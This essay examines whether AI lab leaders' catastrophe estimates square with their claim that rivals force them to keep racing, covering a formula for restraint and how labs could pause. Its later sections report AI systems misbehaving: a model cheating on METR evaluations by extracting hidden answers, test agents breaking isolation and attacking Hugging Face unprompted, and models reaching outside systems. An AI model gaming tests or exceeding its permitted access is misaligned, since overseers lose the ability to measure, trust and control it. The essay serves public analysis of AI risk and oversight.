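# Whether AI Lab Leaders' Catastrophe Estimates Fit Their Claim That Rivals Force Them to Keep Racing

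## Lab leaders' estimates of catastrophe and how soon they expect powerful AI

The leaders of the top AI companies mostly expect AI that matches or surpasses human experts within a few years. Those who estimate the chance of catastrophe put it at roughly 10 to 25 percent, which is alarming but still leaves a good outcome most likely. They expect a good outcome partly because they think they could hold back a dangerous model, or slow down, if problems appeared. But they also say they cannot leave the race, because competitors, including Chinese companies, would continue without them. These positions seem to conflict, because a forecast that counts on slowing down looks too optimistic if nobody can slow down. Whether they do conflict depends first on what the leaders said and which outcomes they were describing.

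Frontier labs are companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. The most relevant here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their leaders usually discuss timing in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI at human level across the whole range of intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI well beyond that level.

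A scaling policy is a lab's published rules on which safeguards it must have in place as its models become more capable. The lab writes these rules and largely judges for itself whether it has kept them. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches a threshold, the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants something similar in law. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes a November 2026 essay in which he proposed blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

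### The estimates and what they cover

People in the field call a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, doom has no agreed meaning, and some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

The meaning of each leader's estimate depends a good deal on the question he was answering. At a conference in July 2023, a journalist asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI, as Oreskovic (2023) reported for Fortune in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. Axios' *Amodei on AI* recounts that two years later, on a stage in Washington, he was asked for his p(doom) and said he hated the term before giving a number. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a 2025 column on AI that escapes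 human control, includes Musk's figure and a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was answering a question about civilization destroying itself in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking about extinction both in TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) and in the Fortune interview that CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) draws on. Amodei returned to the subject on CNN in September 2026, in an interview that NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes at length.

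| Speaker and date | Words | Outcome in question | Latest date the same person gives for powerful AI | Source for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Not specified | January 2026: perhaps one to two years | Oreskovic |
| Amodei, September 2025 | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Not specified; the question was p(doom) | As above | Axios |
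| Amodei, September 2026 | "some chance that things will go wrong", though "not all that high" | AI killing humans | As above | NDTV |
| Musk, 2025 or earlier | Up to 20 percent (a reported figure, not a quotation) | AI destroying the world | None given with the estimate | Axios |
| Pichai, 2025 | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | 2025: "a bit longer" than five years | Axios |
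| Hassabis, July 2025 | No number: "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible" | Human civilization destroying itself | October 2026: two to three years | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Altman, July 2026 | Declined to give a number | AI wiping out humanity | September 2026: OpenAI describes its latest model as AGI | TMZ |
| Altman, September 2026 | No number: "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" | Extinction by the end of the decade | As above | CNA |

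Of these five people, only Amodei and Musk have numerical estimates of catastrophe attributed to them. The press usually gives Musk's as 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent, as *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) does. The familiar range for "lab leaders" therefore comes from only two people.

Amodei's most quoted figure is the 25 percent chance he gave in September 2025 that things go really badly, but he did not list the outcomes he had in mind. Axios had earlier treated his range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". His writing suggests a broader list. In an essay published in September 2026 and excerpted by NDTV, he included among the serious risks losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption. If the 25 percent covers all of these, his estimate for extinction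 alone would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but he gave no breakdown. He also gave a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a middling outcome, so he seems to have been conveying seriousness more than reporting a calculation.

Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high," meaning the danger before anyone responds to it. He said he was an optimist because he thought people would rally as the risk grew, so "pretty high" is not his estimate of how likely catastrophe is after they respond.

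Hassabis declined to give a number, telling Fridman that it would imply a precision that does not exist, because nobody knows how fast these systems will improve or how controllable they will be. Altman likewise told Fortune that he did not know how anyone could arrive at an estimate such as 10 percent. Their objection is reasonable. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, says in Axios that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. But Hassabis still thinks the chance that civilization destroys itself is probably not negligible, and Altman said that companies should act so as to take none of the risks he had been discussing, "and I believe we can". Both men therefore have to explain how a lab under competitive pressure keeps the danger down, just as they would if they had said 10 percent. Google DeepMind's chief AI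 officer also gave no figure beyond "not zero" while disagreeing with Musk's predictions, according to Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

### When they expect it

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejects what he calls doomerism and says that the belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling. He also asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with some 50 million members, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. In the same month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted him as thinking that AI "more capable than everyone" may be only one to two years away. He said this depends on the exponential progress of the past decade continuing, which he granted is not certain.

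His forecast has barely changed. A year earlier, in January 2025, he had spoken of AI becoming better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Both forecasts point to 2027 or 2028. By the end of November 2026, his concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors with less and less human work. He wrote that no model can yet produce the next one unaided, though one might be able to before long. The remark appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post that describes such warnings as something the industry has repeated since 2019.

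Hassabis has considerably shortened his estimate of when AGI will arrive. In December 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was saying around 2030. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. His latest estimate may merit a slight discount because, according to the same article, he has admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. But he sets a high bar for AGI. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In 2025, Pichai, who runs the parent company, still expected AGI to be more than five years away.

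OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that its latest model represents AGI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Altman told Axios that the models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In January, when an interviewer put a similar view of Altman's to Hassabis, he dismissed the idea that AGI was already here.

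So the leaders disagree about what they are predicting as well as when it will arrive. Outsiders dispute the whole schedule. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, sides with Hassabis's more cautious January view in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and expects no AGI this decade. He may be right, but whether the leaders' views are consistent depends on what they themselves believe, and most of them believe that the time left is short.

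The risk estimates are also older than the timeline forecasts. Amodei's 25 percent, Pichai's "pretty high" and Hassabis's "non-negligible" all date from 2025. Hassabis told Fridman that, as AGI came closer, research into the risks probably needed ten times the effort it was getting. Since then he has cut several years off his forecast without publicly revising his view of the danger in either direction. A shorter timeline leaves less time for that research, so one would expect the risk to go up unless something else had improved.

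### What Anthropic staff said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large dataset. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed his post with replies from two colleagues still at Anthropic.

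Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced models, said that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

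Hubinger's estimate may be graver than Amodei's 25 percent, even though the number looks lower, because it covers only the death of everyone within ten years. If the two men agreed, that outcome would have to make up more than two fifths of Amodei's 25 percent. That is possible, and it would make his estimate far graver than a list including economic disruption suggests. Coxon's claim about private fear is harder to weigh because it is one man's report of conversations, without names or numbers. Marks's remark about seniority points the same way, though, and Axios says its reporters had found dozens of insiders increasingly "spooked" over several months. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had also signed a July letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop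 tools for pacing automated AI development.

Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people took it for marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a widespread view that the post was either a communications blunder or a calculated attempt to stir fear. Suspecting marketing is reasonable when a warning makes the product look impressive. That suspicion is less convincing here because Hubinger, the responsible researcher, admitted that his employer does not know how to make the product safe, which is an odd thing to tell investors.

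MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Amodei himself responded on CNN that Saturday. He said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible player and was complaining about the industry's speed, not about Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but his resignation post was harsher than Amodei's account suggests. CBS News quotes it as saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Amodei conceded more than he needed to on the charge that executives soften their language. The next day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* carried his statement that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

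He did not, however, offer a new number. He told CNN that he used to give unconditional probabilities because it was an easy way to express himself, but that a phrase like "a 10% chance" makes the future sound like a roll of the dice. He now prefers to speak of paths, and said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path, where companies and to some extent governments work together, but could be higher than his earlier figures on the wrong one. He did not say how likely the industry is to take the right path, so readers cannot derive an overall estimate from his answer.

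## How a catastrophe estimate can rest on the ability to slow down

What lab leaders say about their rivals bears directly on how likely the industry is to take Amodei's right path. The argument that the leaders' positions conflict goes like this:

1. A leader puts the chance of catastrophe at a moderate level, such as 10 to 25 percent.
2. He puts it no higher partly because he expects people to hold dangerous AI development back.
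3. He also says that rivals would carry on if his own company stopped.
4. If that is true, he should expect only weak restraint.
5. So he should raise his estimate, soften his claim about rivals, or give some other reason for thinking that AI will probably go well.

This argument is about forecasting, and it does not show that the leaders are lying or that they are wrong to build AI. Anthropic has an answer for critics who say it should not build something it considers so dangerous. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company denies any contradiction and calls its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. That reasoning compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, and it would hold equally well if the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent or 80 percent, so it cannot explain why Amodei's figure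 was 25 percent and not much higher. It also rests on the assumption that rivals will carry on.

Determined rivals plausibly make restraint weak, but not necessarily, because a government could impose limits on every company at once. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, seems to accept the inference. A reporter interviewed in a public television segment carried by TPT said Coxon had concluded that no company can develop AI safely given the competition and the race with China, so government has to get involved. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), podcast host Luisa Rodriguez similarly says that even if every company agrees a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first.

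The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the leaders' estimates depend on restraint. None of them appears to have published separate figures for a world that slows down and a world that doesn't. The claim is an inference from remarks in their essays and interviews, and it fits some leaders much better than others.

### How much the estimate should move

A doctor who tells a patient that his risk of a heart attack is low if he takes his tablets is making a conditional estimate. To forecast whether the patient will have a heart attack, the doctor also needs to know how likely he is to take them. If the patient has never finished a prescription, the low figure is the wrong one to quote. Similarly, someone who gives a 25 percent chance that AI goes badly seems to be making a forecast, while someone who says the risk is small if companies behave well is making a conditional estimate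 and has not yet said what they expect to happen.

A simple formula connects the two:

p = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Here p is the overall estimate, c is the chance that developers hold back dangerous development when they need to, a is the risk of catastrophe if they do, and b is the risk if they don't. Both a and b include the possibility that AI turns out to be easy to control and nobody needs to slow down, so b can be well below 100 percent even for someone who thinks racing past a real danger would be fatal.

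Everyone whose models could cause the catastrophe has to hold back, so one careful lab does not make c high. Suppose five labs could each build the dangerous model, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is then only 59 percent. Real labs watch each other closely, so their choices would not be independent, but the example gives some idea of how much lower the chance can be for a whole industry than for one company.

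Now take two imaginary leaders who both say 25 percent. All of the numbers below are made up.

| | Risk with restraint (a) | Risk without it (b) | Chance of restraint (c) | Overall estimate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leader, at the start | 5% | 55% | 60% | 25% |
| First leader, after losing faith in restraint | 5% | 55% | 20% | 45% |
| Second leader, at the start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
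| Second leader, after losing faith in restraint | 20% | 30% | 10% | 29% |

The first leader's original estimate is 0.6 × 5 plus 0.4 × 55, or 3 + 22 = 25 percent. Once he accepts that rivals will probably carry on, it becomes 1 + 44 = 45 percent. The second leader's estimate goes from 10 + 15 = 25 percent to 2 + 27 = 29 percent. Both leaders have cut the chance of restraint by 40 percentage points, but the first must raise his estimate by 20 points and the second by only 4.

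The difference comes from b − a, the gap between the two risks. When c falls, the overall estimate rises by the size of that fall multiplied by the gap, so the tension matters in proportion to how much the speaker thinks restraint would reduce the risk. The second leader can say that nobody will slow down and keep his estimate almost unchanged, because he never thought slowing down would help much. His view that even a careful industry has a one in five chance of catastrophe raises other problems, but little inconsistency.

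If someone states p, a and b, the formula also gives the chance of restraint he must be assuming, which is (b − p) / (b − a). In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) publishes the sort of breakdown that would allow this calculation. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover in five situations, ordered from the most political will to the least. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D a small team inside a company works with limited computing power, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. His estimate is 7 percent for Plan A and 75 percent for Plan E.

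With those two figures as a and b, an overall estimate of 25 percent requires about a 74 percent chance of getting the Plan A world, which is a lot of confidence in international cooperation. If the chance were only 20 percent, the overall risk would be about 61 percent.

This is too crude to test Amodei's number. The world could end up between the two extremes, and a fuller formula would multiply the chance of each plan by its risk and add up the results. Greenblatt was also estimating the risk of AI takeover, which is narrower than things going "really, really badly". His plans differ in how hard people work on safety as well as how much time they have, so slowing down accounts for only part of the 68-point gap. Still, he evidently thinks people's response could matter even more than it does for the first imaginary leader.

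### What Amodei ties the risk to

Amodei has said more than any other lab leader about what his optimism depends on. In an interview with Big Technology Podcast (2025), the host suggested that he was assuming AI could be controlled. Amodei replied that some people hear a 5 or 10 percent risk and conclude that he is rolling the dice, but "That's not the way I think about it." He called AI development a "multi-step game", in which each more powerful generation of models gets more intensive testing, and he speaks up more loudly if safety work falls behind. If models advanced by a few years while alignment techniques stayed where they were in 2025, he said, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot".

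So he treated the risk as something that could change, and slowing down was among the things he would call for if the danger grew. But moments later, in the same answer, he said that one company's willingness to slow down would not stop the other companies or America's geopolitical adversaries, and that there was "very little latitude here". He imagined telling everyone to stop, including China, but didn't think they would listen, so he was counting on restraint while doubting that rivals would join in.

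It is less sharp than it looks, though, because slowing down was his fallback. He said he was warning about the risk "so that we don't have to slow down", and he hoped that faster progress in safety research would make that possible. He also said that control had improved with every model and that he saw no evidence that control was impossible. In the formula's terms, he hoped to lower b. If the 25 percent estimate he gave two months later rested mainly on that hope, rivals' behavior should affect it only modestly, at least where rivals adopt the same safety techniques.

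By September 2026 he put much more weight on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". This is a claim that b − a is large. He also described what he feared without that time. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He thought a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

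He thought differently about slowing down in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models then were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any significant way, so he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, slowing down reduces risk only when researchers have something useful to do with the time, and b − a has grown as models have improved. His 2023 estimate therefore probably did not rely on an immediate pause, though it may have relied on a later one.

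Other leaders have endorsed the general idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis as saying that the essay "points towards the right path forward", with details still to work out. Presumably both think pacing would make some difference to safety, but they did not say how much, and neither has given an overall estimate to correct.

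Amodei (2026) stated his view most clearly two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether its developers will withhold it, by choice or under obligation, if they see signs of trouble. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He accepts that the risks can never be zero, but says that with the right choices "we can make them very small".

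This passage is good evidence that restraint is part of Amodei's case, but it doesn't show how large a part, because careful training and better inspection could also lower the risk and he doesn't rank them. He also doesn't say that companies and governments will make the right choices, so the passage doesn't show that he expects the risk to be "very small". His warnings are often conditional in this way. In January 2026, Axios summarized his message as a danger of civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention", which also leaves open whether the intervention will come.

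His remarks to CNN about a right and a wrong path fit the same pattern and allow a rough calculation. Suppose the "very low" risk on the right path is 2 percent. If the wrong path carries a 40 percent risk, an overall estimate of 25 percent implies a 39 percent chance of taking the right path. If the wrong path carries a 60 percent risk, that chance rises to 60 percent. He might reject all of these numbers, and the right path as he describes it includes cooperation as well as delay. But his words suggest a wide gap between the two risks, which makes him more like the first imaginary leader than the second. If so, his beliefs about his rivals ought to matter a great deal to his estimate.

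### What Anthropic's promise to stop would add

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely. He adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This promise covers very little of the restraint that a moderate estimate might depend on. Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible. A single alarming model would not show that, because the company could still believe that it knew how to fix the problem, or soon would. The promise also applies only to Anthropic. Amodei himself says that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so Anthropic's departure would leave the others to decide for themselves and would change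 c little.

Pacing, which Amodei distinguishes from halting, could do more. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Someone can consistently expect a slowdown while thinking a halt infeasible. However, the part of his September plan that Anthropic adopted on its own was embedded evaluators, independent reviewers with employee-like access inside the company. They can check whether a lab keeps its promises, but their presence does not slow anyone down. Amodei looks to coordination for common limits on the rate of progress, first among companies, with government support, and then among countries. He admits that some of these steps may be much harder than others.

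Amodei may also be too optimistic about how safe a careful industry would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing at the frontier to pull other labs toward better practices. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

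If Mowshowitz is right, *a* is high as well as *b*. Slowing down as Amodei proposes would then help less than he thinks, and the conflict between his estimate and his claims about rivals would matter less. But his estimate would be too low whatever his rivals did.

Musk is the only other leader who has given a number, and the argument fits him much less well. Axios quotes him in July 2025, just after his company released its Grok-4 model, as saying that AI would most likely be good. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. He said nothing there about anybody holding a model back. He supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but that doesn't show what his earlier figure assumed. On this evidence, his estimate could reflect optimism about the technology itself or be just a guess,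 and it would be unfair to accuse him of counting on restraint he doesn't expect.

### Pichai's view that the danger corrects itself

Sundar Pichai comes closest to saying outright that his optimism depends on how people respond. In an interview that PPC Land (2025) dates to 5 June 2025, Lex Fridman estimated the chance of AI destroying human civilization at about 10 percent and asked for Pichai's estimate. Pichai gave no number. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he said that if p(doom) is high, then at some point all of humanity will be "aligned in making sure that's not the case". He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk and said it was why he was optimistic, even though he thought the underlying risk was high.

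In the formula, this means that c rises with b, because people who see a greater danger try harder to prevent it. A strong enough response could make the overall risk fall while the underlying danger grows. With invented figures again, suppose that a is 5 percent, b is 30 percent and c is 50 percent. The overall risk is then 17.5 percent. If b doubles to 60 percent and the alarm raises c to 90 percent, the overall risk drops to 10.5 percent.

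Unlike Amodei in his remark about the right choices, Pichai is predicting what people will do. He doesn't quite predict that they will slow down, because he spoke only of making "more progress" against the problem, which could mean more safety research with no delay. But if humanity did unite to prevent a catastrophe, it would be strange for it to do nothing about the speed of development.

This view has some merit, since people often act on a danger once it becomes hard to ignore. Amodei's own turn toward pacing came after an alarming incident. But people have to respond before the catastrophe, so the danger has to become apparent early, in a form they can recognize and survive. The response also depends on people hearing about the underlying risk. If Pichai tells them that things will probably be fine because they will rally, and they absorb only that things will probably be fine, they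 have less reason to rally.

Pichai also acknowledged that while a large organization can achieve almost anything if everyone in it is working toward the same goal, "it's very tough to organize all of humanity that way". He described his confidence that humanity would manage it anyway as "a lot of faith".

Alarm can also discourage a slowdown. When a New York Times columnist asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the government could step in to stop an AI danger that was out of control, he replied "I don't know", according to the Axios column that quoted Pichai. Vance worried that the United States might pause and China might not, which would leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous is also evidence that it is worth having first, so for a government that thinks as Vance does, a higher underlying risk could make a slowdown less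 likely.

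## What a lab needs in order to control the pace

A government or lab that wants to slow AI down must also be able to do so. People use "pause" for at least four different actions, each of which addresses different risks.

| Act | Risks it reduces | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a public release | Outsiders misusing the model; failures in customers' systems | The model doing harm from inside the lab; theft; staff using it to build a stronger successor |
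| Restricting internal use | Harm from the model's own actions inside the lab; AI speeding up AI development | Theft; work on successors by people and older models |
| Delaying training | Whatever a stronger model would bring, for as long as the delay lasts | Anything that existing models can already do |
| Slowing the whole field | The same risks at every lab that takes part | Labs that stay out or cheat |

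Labs have been withholding releases for years. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Delaying a release made sense when the main danger was what customers might do with a model, but it doesn't reduce the danger from a model already in use inside the lab. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own tests, so keeping them from the public could not have prevented the attack. A lab could even withhold every new model and still make faster progress, if its researchers used those models to build better ones.

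According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants legislation under which labs would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. The authorities would be able to block any of these steps. By the end of November, Anthropic had itself paused the general release of new frontier models, pushed back the full internal deployment of one model, and delayed pretraining the next, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

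A lab can control its own pace only if it notices the danger in time, someone has the authority to order a halt, and the halt covers all the work that creates the danger. Whether the halt also lowers the overall risk depends largely on what everyone else does.

### Noticing the danger in time

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model repeatedly tried to cheat, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested using the same setup.

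The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. If METR counted them as failures, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots.

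Suppose a lab had promised to halt at 100 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed that line would have depended on a scoring decision.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That was reasonable, but the trend is a weak guide to sudden jumps in ability, which are one of the main things a warning system has to catch.

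Measuring whether a model is trustworthy is harder still. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had detected the misbehavior and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers cannot determine whether it has by examining the model shortly before its release. They would need deep access to the lab's internal systems. METR also lacked a regulator's independence, since it worked under a confidentiality agreement. It says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on private information.

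The July attack shows a different failure, in which OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but did not understand them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured, compiled a timeline. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating on May 12. A team noticed that month but did not grasp the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

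The attack ran from July 11 to 13. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these evaluations. Another agent incident that year, involving access to Medicare in June, went unnoticed until August.

The early signs look clearer in hindsight than they were, and a large lab probably sees a lot of odd behavior that comes to nothing. Still, about two months passed between the first unauthorized messages and the attack, and OpenAI didn't know whose agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. At Anthropic, four models reached outside computer systems during tests because a contractor had left them connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security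 failures* (2026). The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

How much these delays matter depends on the danger. If models gradually get better at helping people make weapons, a lab can test for that over months, and a week's delay may not matter much. But a leader who expects to hold AI back once danger appears may be warned too late if a swarm of agents can do serious damage over a weekend.

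### Who can order a halt

OpenAI's board had legal control of the company in November 2023, when it fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated Altman. The company pushed out the board members most focused on safety. Staff might accept a delayed model more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive. But a board can't enforce a long halt if most of the staff oppose it and a rival will hire them.

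When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted an explicit power to halt releases. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and stayed under the control of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints the directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

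The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but the terms do not mention a power to stop a training run or ban internal use. The committee can require safeguards, and it might be able to argue that these include such a stop or ban. Otherwise, its clearest authority is over public release, and that authority would not have helped in July.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025). As of September 2026, every other member of the nonprofit's board sat on both. Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data held up others, and that nobody pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging, but notes that the committee's members work part-time and that there is no public evidence they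 have their own staff to help oversee the company. The committee can only halt work it knows about, and as of September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed whether it told the committee about the warning signs before the July attack.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, while the companies building it faced few of the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board, but it does not manage daily operations (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*) and has no direct power to dismiss Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To stop a training run against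 his wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule him. This process may be too slow for an emergency.

Anthropic's seven founders also kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members at the time of the filing were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders to end a pause, but it would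 also be hard for anyone outside the company to force one.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, so the listing did not oblige it to put profit first. It warned investors that this duty might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. On paper, the duty is weaker than that of OpenAI's directors, because Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' financial interests even on safety questions.

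The stronger pressure is commercial. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business does. After a six-month halt to releases, all its models would be at least six months old, and models that old brought in less than a fifth of that quarter's revenue. Customers might keep buying them if rivals had nothing newer to sell, so the cost of a halt depends on whether other labs also stop.

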